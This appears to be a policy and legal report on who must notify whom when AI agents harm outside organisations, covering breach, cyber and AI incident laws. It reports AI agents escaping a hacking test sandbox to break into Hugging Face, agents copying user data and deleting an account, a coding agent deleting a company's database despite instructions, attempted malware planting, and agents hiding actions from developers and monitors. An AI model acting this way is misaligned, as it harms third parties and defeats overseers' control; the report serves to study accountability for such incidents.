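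It still makes sense for victims to keep some details secret, but they can announce an attack without revealing how it was done. The agents got in through weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, and publishing those weaknesses before fixing them would have helped the next intruder.

Disclosure norms allow for some urgency. When Anthropic finds a weakness in someone else's software that attackers are already using, it aims to publish after seven days. If the software's maintainers don't respond to a report within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator. Seven days is much better than 90, but OpenAI's agents spent less time than that inside Hugging Face.

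The remedy also differs. A patch takes time to write and every user then has to install it, but an operator can often stop an agent in minutes. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alarm. The developer may later need to retrain the model or improve its monitoring, but the victim has nothing to install. The useful promises to a victim would be that somebody reads the message at any hour, searches the logs and can shut down the agent.

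#### Notices in the other direction

Much of the known reporting has gone from developer to victim. According to Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by September 26. The activity came from training and test runs, so the figure doesn't measure harm by customers' agents. OpenAI sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without permission or affected the availability of its services. A notice doesn't necessarily mean the agents saw private data. The total also doesn't show how many organisations had already noticed the activity or tried to complain.

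OpenAI's models accessed the websites of four Australian government bodies without authorisation in June, and OpenAI found the activity in mid-August. It notified the agencies between September 10 and 24, roughly four to six weeks later. OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of records at the time, and some delay is understandable while staff check what happened. But a software vendor that took this long to pass on news of an active attack would far exceed the seven days that Anthropic sets for others.

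OpenAI acknowledged part of the gap when a spokesperson told ITPro that the AI community had no clear standard yet for reporting misalignment during training, testing and use (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

### Why abuse desks are a better model

An abuse desk is the team at an internet provider or hosting company that handles complaints about customers' activity, such as spam or attacks on other people's computers. Public registries list a contact for most blocks of network addresses. A victim looks up the address an attack is coming from and sends the provider the relevant log entries, with times.

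A victim can report this way while the harm is still going on, without having to explain how the attack works or keep it secret. It also doesn't matter whether the attacker is a human, an ordinary program or an AI agent, because the provider can match the address and time to a customer and then warn that customer or cut off the connection. In the wholesaler example, the supplier couldn't tell whose agent had changed its delivery schedule, but its complaint to the hosting company still reached the wholesaler.

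Abuse desks can also stop an attack that comes from another victim's machine. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a sandbox that belonged to a customer of Modal. If Modal had received a complaint, it could have shut down the sandbox, which was one of the places the agents operated from, though they might have moved elsewhere. The complaint would have led Modal to the customer, who had only left the sandbox exposed, and Modal probably wouldn't have discovered that the agents were OpenAI's.

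Some of these desks act within hours, but others are slow or never answer. Large providers receive so many complaints, many of them generated automatically, that an urgent one can sit among thousands of routine ones. "Bulletproof" hosting companies attract criminals by promising to ignore complaints. If an agent connects through Tor, victims also can't trace it by filing a complaint.

Like an internet provider, an AI developer that hosts models has paying customers, keeps at least some records, and can suspend an account. But it would usually have to match a complaint to a customer by something other than a network address, such as text the agent had written or read. Abuse desks also show that publishing a contact address isn't enough. The developer would need staff available at all hours who could tell a real attack from a mistaken or malicious complaint and had the authority to stop a customer's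 agent.

### Does the EU's Cyber Resilience Act reach AI agents?

The Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Until now, companies mostly disclosed vulnerabilities voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). The Act probably covers some agents as products, but it seldom requires anyone to report the harm those agents do to strangers.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the Act's reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, more than a year before most of its other rules. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists two things that manufacturers must report: vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect those products' security. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification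 within 72, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Both go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA. The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, so the Act speeds up notification but not detection.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers software, hardware and remote data processing, according to Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline*, so a coding agent that people install on their computers would probably count as a product. An agent used only through a website is a harder case, because the Act treats remote processing as part of a product and doesn't cover every online service.

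The bigger limit is what triggers a report. Suppose a coding agent sold in the EU breaks into a stranger's server through a weakness in the server's database software. The Act would affect the companies differently:

- The database company would probably have to report that someone was exploiting its product. But the Act defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and it's debatable whether an agent is one if nobody told it to attack.
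- The agent's manufacturer would probably have nothing to report, because the security of its own product was intact. This would change if a criminal had exploited a vulnerability in the agent to take control of it.
- The server's owner would have no duty to report as a victim. The owner could report voluntarily, and the authorities could pass the information to a manufacturer if they knew which one was involved.

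Sorena adds that manufacturers have duties to notify users. So if the break-in counted as active exploitation, the database company would have to tell the server's owner about the weakness. The agent's manufacturer wouldn't have to notify the owner, because the owner doesn't use the agent.

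## Does breach notification law cover harm done by someone else's agent?

Breach notification law covers some of this harm, but it puts the duty to report on the victim. If an agent breaks into a company and copies its customers' records, the company may have to tell a regulator and the customers once it finds out. These laws generally don't require the agent's operator to tell the company, even if the operator has a complete log of the break-in.

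Lawmakers put the duty to report a data theft on the organisation that held the data, because a criminal would ignore it. That makes sense for ordinary hacking. But the operator of an AI agent may be a well-known company that obeys the law, and it may be the only party that can find out what happened.

### Who must tell whom, and how fast

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. Under Article 33 (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), a controller must notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A controller that doesn't yet have all the details can send them in stages. A processor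 that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller "without undue delay".

*Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a guide by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, explains that Article 34 adds a duty to inform the people concerned if the risk to them is high. Failing to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

These rules may soon loosen. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* reports that the European Commission has proposed a 96-hour deadline and wants companies to notify the regulator only of higher-risk breaches. EU governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that talks can't begin until Parliament has agreed its own. The new deadline and threshold would leave the duty to notify with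 the same organisations, but regulators would hear about fewer minor breaches.

In the United States, every state has its own breach law. California's gives a business 30 calendar days from "discovery or notification" of a breach to tell the residents whose information was taken, according to GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025). The business can take longer if the police need the delay, or if it has to determine the breach's scope and secure its systems. A business that holds someone else's information must tell the owner immediately after discovering the breach. A business that has to notify more than 500 residents must also send the state's attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of notifying them. Unlike the GDPR, California's law has no exception for breaches that seem unlikely to hurt anyone, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California* notes.

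Companies listed on US stock markets must also disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material, meaning important to investors. They must do so in a public filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) quotes the rule as requiring that decision "without unreasonable delay after discovery", so a company that reasonably takes two weeks to assess an incident could still file on time.

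The SEC rule covers information systems that a company owns or uses, according to the definition in BDO's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*. If a listed company's agent broke into someone else's server, the rule would probably not require the company to disclose the break-in. The company might still have to tell investors for another reason, such as an expensive lawsuit.

The EU's NIS2 directive aims to keep important services running, whether or not an incident involves personal data. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. Under Article 23, an organisation that becomes aware of a significant incident affecting its services must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due a month after the fuller notification. Where appropriate,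 the organisation must also tell its customers if the incident is likely to disrupt their service.

The nearest American equivalent, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), became law in 2022, but companies don't have to report under it until CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issues a final rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report an incident after they reasonably believe it happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

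CIRCIA's reporting duty would also fall on victims. The law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a rule under which large parts of industry would have to report "when they become victims of cybersecurity incidents".

#### Which kinds of harm count

Under the GDPR, a breach includes the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data as well as unauthorised access to it. California's law applies only when someone acquires the data, and only to certain kinds, such as a name together with a passport number or an email address together with its password.

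The difference would matter in the run where Anthropic's Opus 4.7 copied users' email addresses from a real company and deleted one user's account. Either act could be a breach under the GDPR. Under California's law, the deletion wouldn't count, and copying the addresses would count only if the agent had also obtained passwords or other information the law lists. The agent also collected chat histories, which might count if they included, for example, someone's name and medical history.

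An operator can have duties under these laws when it holds the affected data. PocketOS held booking data for car rental companies, and its own agent deleted its database. If the GDPR applied, PocketOS would probably be the companies' processor and would have to tell them about the loss. It would owe this notice because it held the data, whether or not it ran the agent.

Many other harms, such as the attack on Shambaugh's reputation and the Fedora agent's meddling, fall outside these data laws because neither agent is known to have broken into a system that held personal data.

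### An example with three companies

Suppose company A runs an AI agent. On Monday, June 1, the agent breaks into company B, which handles travel bookings, and copies 5,000 records containing names and passport numbers. Of these, 2,000 concern B's own customers, and the other 3,000 belong to C, a hotel chain that pays B to store them. B and C both have many customers in the EU and California, and B is listed on a US stock exchange.

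B discovers the break-in at 9 a.m. on June 8 and tells C at 9 a.m. the next day. If no exception applies, these are the deadlines:

| Who has the duty | Whom it must tell | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | Data protection regulator, about its own customers | 9 a.m. on June 11 |
| B | C, about C's customers | Without undue delay under the GDPR, immediately under California law |
| C | Data protection regulator, about its customers | 9 a.m. on June 12 |
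| B and C | Their EU customers, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| B | Its Californian customers | July 8 |
| C | Its Californian customers | July 9 |
| B | Investors, if it decides on June 10 that the incident is material | June 16 |
| B | National cybersecurity authorities, if NIS2 applies and the incident is significant | 9 a.m. on June 9 for the early warning and June 11 for the fuller notification |
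| A | Nobody, under these laws | None |

C's deadlines come a day later than B's because C learns of the breach from B, and each company in the chain depends on the one before it for notice.

Now suppose B notices nothing. On July 20, somebody at A reads the agent's log and realises what it did. If A says nothing, none of the deadlines in the table begins. B isn't aware of a breach, so it has nothing to report and no reason to contact C. The 5,000 people don't learn that a stranger has a copy of their passport details.

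If A writes to B that day, California's 30 days begin with that "notification", so B has until August 19 to tell its Californian customers. The GDPR's 72 hours begin when B is aware of the breach. B might reasonably need a short investigation before it counts as aware, since a message from a stranger about an AI agent could be a mistake or a scam.

A's records could also help B write its report. Article 33 requires the report to include, where possible, the approximate number of people and records involved. If B keeps its logs for only 30 days, it will have deleted those from June 1 by the time it hears from A. A's log may then be the only evidence of what the agent copied.

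The earliest break-in in Anthropic's review dated from April. If the GDPR applied, an organisation that first heard of a break-in from Anthropic on July 27 would still have had until July 30 to notify a regulator. Anthropic published its account on July 30 too. The victims' names and locations aren't public, so we can't tell whether any of them had to report anything or did so.

A victim that fails to notice a breach may still be liable. Thomas Helbing notes that poor data security and a missing notification are separate violations of the GDPR, and that regulators can punish both. Regulators might therefore fine B for leaving its systems exposed even if it reported the breach within hours of hearing from A. The risk of a fine gives B a reason to improve its security, but it doesn't help B learn about a break-in that only A can see.

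### What else could oblige the operator to speak?

#### Contract

A contract, if there is one, is the most straightforward source of a duty to notify. B could require its suppliers to report any incident in which their agents reach B's systems. In an alert on Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their contracts with AI providers, testing firms and sandbox platforms require such notice, including for incidents that begin in vendor relationships they aren't party to.

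That last category is hard to cover. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had no reason to negotiate a contract with Anthropic or the firm that built the test. Anthropic could have required its testing partner to notify strangers, but strangers usually can't enforce a contract they didn't sign unless it was meant to benefit them.

Platform terms apply to more people, since anyone who opens a GitHub account accepts its rules. In another alert, Lowenstein Sandler writes that breaching a platform's terms may be the most immediate legal ground for a claim, and notes that GitHub confirmed a violation in AISI's case. These terms let the platform suspend an account, but they don't necessarily require the account holder to warn other users.

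#### Negligence

B could sue A for negligence, but it would have to show that A owed it a duty of care, that A failed to meet that duty, and that the failure caused harm the law compensates. B might argue that A was negligent both in deploying the agent and in staying silent after finding the log.

The second argument has some support in American law. Someone who creates a continuing danger, even innocently, can have a duty to take reasonable care to limit the harm. But lawyers usually state this rule for physical injury or damage. Copied records mostly cause financial loss or worry, and courts are more reluctant to award damages for those. B's case would be stronger if A's agent had left something behind that was still causing harm, such as malware or a changed setting that let other intruders in.

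The risk of a lawsuit can also discourage A from telling B, because doing so would give B the evidence it needs to sue. But if B finds out another way, a court may view A's silence as worse than the original accident, particularly if more data went missing in the meantime.

#### Computer misuse laws

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar laws elsewhere make it an offence to enter a computer without permission. Lowenstein Sandler writes that the Act and state trespass laws may be relevant to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

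These laws mostly require intent, so they are hard to apply when the operator didn't know what its agent was doing. The law firm considers it important whether the agent understood that its targets were real, but adds that the answer wouldn't by itself settle whether anyone had the required intent. An operator that read its agent's log and then kept using the stolen passwords would face much greater legal risk.

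Computer misuse laws punish the break-in but don't generally require the intruder to report it to the victim, so even a conviction wouldn't create the duty B needs. Lawyers may also advise an operator worried about prosecution to say as little as possible.

#### Data protection law, once the operator has the data

A now has 5,000 people's passport details in its logs. If A decides how to use or store them, it may be a controller under the GDPR, with duties of its own. If someone then steals the logs, A would clearly have to consider notifying the regulator and the people affected.

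A might have to contact those people even without a second theft. Article 14 of the GDPR requires a controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned to tell that person within a reasonable time, at most a month, and to say where the data came from. A would therefore have to tell B's customers that it had obtained their details from B, and B might first hear of the break-in from one of them.

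There are exceptions, including when contacting people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A could also argue that it wasn't a controller before its staff discovered the records, and it might delete them immediately afterwards. Deleting them would protect the customers from a second theft but could destroy the evidence B needs. It would be safer for A to restrict access to the records, tell B, and agree with B when to delete them.

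A more speculative argument is that California's law, read very literally, could require A to tell B. A business that "maintains" personal information it doesn't own must tell the owner immediately if an unauthorised person has acquired it. A now maintains a copy of records it doesn't own, and its own agent acquired them without permission. But under the law, a breach must compromise information the business maintains, and B, not A, was maintaining the records when the agent broke in. A court would probably find the argument strained.

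The same law makes an exception when a business's employee or "agent" obtains information in good faith for that business's purposes. "Agent" here legally means someone who acts on another's behalf, and lawmakers didn't have AI in mind. The exception wouldn't help A, because its agent was working for A and the information was B's. A company whose own AI agent opened the wrong customer file might try to claim the exception, but it's debatable whether software can be an agent in this sense.

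#### What the lawyers left open

Lowenstein Sandler treats these grounds as issues that companies should prepare for, and doesn't say that any of them required OpenAI or Anthropic to warn the organisations their agents entered. Its main concern is that the party that caused the harm often holds the best record of it but may not look at that record until something else prompts it to. This delay can affect when the victim has to notify others.

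The firm's alerts contradict each other about who noticed. In its alert about Anthropic's disclosure, the firm says that "in both matters", meaning the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the affected companies hadn't identified the activity, although it also mentions that the victim of OpenAI's agents had already gone to the FBI. In the later alert, it correctly says that Hugging Face noticed first. This matters for the firm's advice to victims, because a victim that notices for itself, as Hugging Face did, can begin working out its legal duties without waiting for the operator.

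Breach notification laws don't specify whether an operator owes a stranger a duty of care, or when it becomes responsible for data its agent copied. Courts may therefore have to decide these questions, which are likely to cause the hardest disagreements.

### Have notification laws changed what companies do?

There is some evidence that breach notification laws reduce harm after a breach, but much less that they help anyone notice one. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared US states before and after they adopted these laws, using data from 2002 to 2009. They estimated in 2011 that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. People who received a notice may have protected their accounts, companies may have improved their security to avoid having to send one, or both.

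The study is old, and identity theft is only one result of a breach. The study also can't show whether companies began looking harder for intruders. The shorter detection times Mandiant reported don't show this either, because security tools and attackers' methods changed over the same years.

In theory, a duty to notify that begins when a company discovers a breach could discourage companies from looking for one. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has broken into its systems. A search would cost $20,000 and would certainly find any intruder. If it found one, the company would have to spend $500,000 on notices, lawyers and compensation, so the expected cost of searching is $70,000.

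If the company doesn't search, an outsider may still report the break-in. The company would then pay the same $500,000, plus another $500,000 in fines and claims for its poor security.

| Chance that an outsider exposes the break-in, if there was one | Expected cost of not searching | Expected cost of searching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| 70% | $70,000 | $70,000 |
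| 90% | $90,000 | $70,000 |

A company that cared only about these costs would search if the chance of exposure was above 70%. Real companies have other reasons to search, such as protecting their own secrets and keeping their customers. A higher fine for poor security would make searching worthwhile at a lower chance of exposure. But the example shows that outside detection can help before anyone complains, because a company that expects outsiders to notice has more reason to check for itself.

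The incentive is weaker for an operator in A's position. If A searches its logs and finds the break-in, it gets no credit under breach notification law for telling B, and it may face a lawsuit it could otherwise have avoided. If it doesn't search, it misses no deadline under these laws. B would have to notice the intruder and trace it to A, which earlier cases suggest is difficult.

Anthropic and OpenAI searched their records and notified victims without a clear duty to do so, but they were under intense public attention and had the staff for the work. Their conduct is weak evidence of what a small company would do if it found an unrelated company's customer records in its agent's log and nobody was asking about them.

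## What do the new AI incident laws require, and of whom?

The new laws require AI developers to report the most serious incidents to a government authority, usually within 15 days of finding out. None requires a developer whose agent harms an organisation to tell that organisation. Most of the 2026 incidents probably triggered no clear duty to report, because the harm was too small or happened during a test.

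| Law | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Applies from | Must the developer tell the affected party? | Can outsiders report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days after awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2, 2026, on paper | No | They can complain that someone broke the Act |
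| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | August 2, 2025 | No | Yes, under the Code |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days after discovery | January 1, 2026 | No | Yes, to the same office |
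| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of frontier models, to a new state office | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | No | Probably |
| China's rules on cybersecurity incidents | Operators of the affected networks, to the authorities | Damage above set levels | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | November 1, 2025 | No | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a US bill) | Large AI companies, to the Secretary of Homeland Security | 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, or some kinds of loss of control | 15 days after awareness | Not in force | No | The bill has no route for them |

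Breach notification laws, which put the duty on the victim, can apply alongside these.

### What the EU requires

Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in education, employment or law enforcement. The European Commission says that AI agents aren't a separate category under the Act, so an agent is high-risk only if it is used for a purpose the Act lists or is part of certain regulated products. A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database usually wouldn't be high-risk, and neither would the wholesaler's ordering agent in the earlier example.

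The provider reports the incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the rules) in the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* lets a provider send an incomplete report first and the rest later. The provider must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it can't alter the system in a way that might spoil the evidence. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It could presumably warn the victim, but the article doesn't require it to.

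artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* says the duty to report starts on August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed many of its high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or, for AI in regulated products, to August 2, 2028. The Council of the EU (2026) mentions only three sections of the Act when explaining the delay, and Article 73 isn't in any of them, so the duty seems to have begun on time. But one of those sections contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little to apply to before December 2027.

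The delay also postpones a duty in Article 26 that would have helped with detection, which is for deployers to inform the provider immediately if they identify a serious incident. Guidance on Article 73 is late as well. The Commission was supposed to issue it by August 2, 2025, but published only a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the EU had changed the dates.

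Article 55 matters more for the incidents in this report. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause very large-scale harm. These providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

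"Without undue delay" is vague, but a voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* lists five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI has signed the whole Code. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it only has to report "without undue delay."

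The Code also comes closest of these rules to requiring companies to listen to outsiders. Signatories have to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models, and give users and third parties clear channels for reporting them. As written, this would cover someone whose server an agent had attacked, but the reporting routes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer still fit researchers better than victims.

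### What California, New York and China require

California's SB 53 was the first state law of its kind in the US. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report incidents to the state, not the public, and only if the incidents kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. "Catastrophic" refers to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If the danger to life is imminent, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

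In the version Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, the law excludes tests under only one reporting trigger, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED is therefore slightly too broad in saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running when its agents got loose. That test, ExploitGym, was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so someone could argue that OpenAI had to report its agents' concealment if it was serious enough. The break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the other triggers because it isn't known to have injured anyone or caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage.

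SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from members of the public. The form must cover the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Sinan Can Demir could have supplied the date and description, but an attempt to plant malware in a small GitHub project doesn't qualify. He also thought he was dealing with a human, so he couldn't have said whether the developer was using the model internally. The office has no express duty to pass reports from the public on to the developer.

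From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports. The summary could show how many reports came from the public and how many from developers, if the office chooses to count them separately. But the thresholds are so high that there may be few reports.

New York's RAISE Act will require faster reports. Developers will have to notify a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. The version that legislators passed in 2025 covered a broader range of incidents, including a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The break-in at Hugging Face might well have met that test. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, so developers will have to report sooner in New York, but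 mostly about the same rare events.

China's incident rules, like breach laws, require the organisation whose network was damaged to report the incident. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and most other companies have four. These deadlines are far shorter than the American and European ones. Separate Chinese rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to run a complaints channel and deal with complaints promptly. Those rules are mainly about content and users, so it isn't clear how far they would help an organisation that someone's AI agent had hacked.

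### Can a victim complain to the EU?

A victim that knows whose agent attacked it can complain in the EU, but the channels are poorly suited to such complaints. According to the European Commission's *Recital 170*, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the AI Act should be able to complain to a market surveillance authority. The Commission also has a complaints tool for AI systems supervised by the AI Office. Latvijas Banka notes that affected individuals and companies can use it without any professional connection to the provider.

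But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. Those complaints go through a separate channel, open only to "downstream providers", which are companies that have built AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) tells complainants to explain why they qualify.

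Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital supplier's server and the model's developer never reports it. The supplier can formally complain that the developer broke Article 55 only if it sells a chatbot built on the same model, whatever damage the agent did. Otherwise, it could still write informally to the AI Office, which might act on the letter.

These are also channels for accusing a company of breaking the law, and a victim may not know whether the developer has done so.

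### Which incidents would have triggered a report?

| Incident | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | AI Kill Switch Act, if it were law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Disputed, because OpenAI never released the main model | Probably not, unless the agents' deception counted | Probably not, because it began in a structured test |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Disputed, and the answer may differ by model | Probably not | Probably not, for the same reason |
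| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | OpenAI filed a report | Probably not | Unclear |
| PocketOS's deleted database | Probably not | No | Possibly, as a loss of control |

Of these cases, only the PocketOS one came from ordinary use. A law written for catastrophes will not cover most harms of this size, which are likely to be much more common than catastrophes.

Nearly all the duties also fall on developers. AISI was the operator in Demir's case, and the incident laws in Europe and the US place no duty on a testing body that runs somebody else's model. They place none on the wholesaler in the earlier example either, whatever it finds in its agent's log.

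#### The exemption for testing and research

It is an open legal question whether the EU AI Act covers an agent that escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy association IAPP, adds that another article puts such models outside the Act altogether. OpenAI has said that an internal-only research model was the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face, and by that description the model would be exempt.

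There are three arguments that the Act could still apply. First, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it's unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. The Act's definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial to gather data, which doesn't fit an accidental break-in well. Second, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, so a company with models on the market arguably has duties that begin before release. Third, part of the attack on Hugging Face came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI described only the main model as pre-release.

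The last argument could apply to some of Anthropic's cases and not others, though the distinction makes no difference to the organisations that the agents broke into. One case involved a research model that Anthropic never released, and another involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. For the rest, the argument may depend on whether the model was already on the EU market on the day of the break-in.

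#### When the clock starts

All the developers' deadlines begin when the developer discovers or becomes aware of the incident, though Article 73 also counts a deployer's awareness. Anthropic took at least six months to find its January break-in, so even a strict 15-day rule would have produced a very late report.

An outside party can start the reporting period sooner, but only by contacting the developer. Hugging Face had caught the agents by July 13, and OpenAI worked out that they were its own on July 20. If the Code's five-day deadline had applied, it would have fallen on July 25. If Hugging Face had known on July 13 to call OpenAI, the deadline would have fallen on July 18, a week earlier. A way to trace the agents would have made this possible without a change in the law.

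The German wiki is the best example so far of outside detection ending in an official report. Researchers worked out that OpenAI's agents had been using the site, OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier then confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. According to The Next Web, Regnier wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. The timing matters because Reuters had established that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company commented publicly. The researchers may therefore have prompted the disclosure without being the reason OpenAI found out.

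It's also unclear which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. The Next Web points out that nobody had shown any theft or measurable harm, and that neither of the two deadlines it cites clearly applies to an agent that merely behaves in a way nobody intended. OpenAI may have reported more than it had to. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to file one when in doubt.

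### How officials have reacted

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced this bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that the agents at Hugging Face were its own. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the representatives cited the incident as an example of the problem. But the bill probably would not have required OpenAI to report it.

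The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. Covered incidents are sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, a system hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitor, and a loss-of-control scenario. All four count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the exclusion can't have been a response to that case.

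OpenAI might not be able to rely fully on the exclusion. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent loose on another company's servers is no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and an ExploitGym run could still qualify as that after the agents have escaped.

The bill is broader than the state laws for agents in ordinary use. It sets no minimum amount of damage for a loss-of-control scenario, which includes a system acting against its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context". PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands without a request, but it is unclear whether a small company's database counts as high-stakes. The duty would apply only to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the technology, and only for systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million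 to buy.

The bill would exempt nonpublic information in the reports from freedom of information requests. If the government ordered a shutdown, the company would have to notify the system's operators and users as far as practicable, but not organisations that the system had attacked. In a statement from the Office of Representative Lieu, the sponsors say that incident reports would let people learn from failures "instead of only hearing about them after the fact". That could be true for the Department of Homeland Security, but a victim could still hear about the failure late or not at all.

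#### Letters and subpoenas

Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive on August 7 about the break-in by one of the company's models, which she identifies as Muse Spark 1.1 (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked when and how Meta first detected the activity, when it notified the affected organisations, and whether it told any federal agency. Meta's public confirmation includes none of these details. She also asked for Meta's standard process for notifying and helping an organisation that one of its models has broken into, and gave the company until September 7 to answer.

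A company can choose how much of a senator's letter to answer, because the letter isn't a legal order. State officials have stronger powers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. These demands could reveal much about who knew what and when, but only for incidents that are already public.

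#### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission began using its new powers within weeks of getting them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent its first information requests by September 9, to developers it didn't name. On October 9 the Commission's *AI scientific panel*, a group of outside experts, held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of models.

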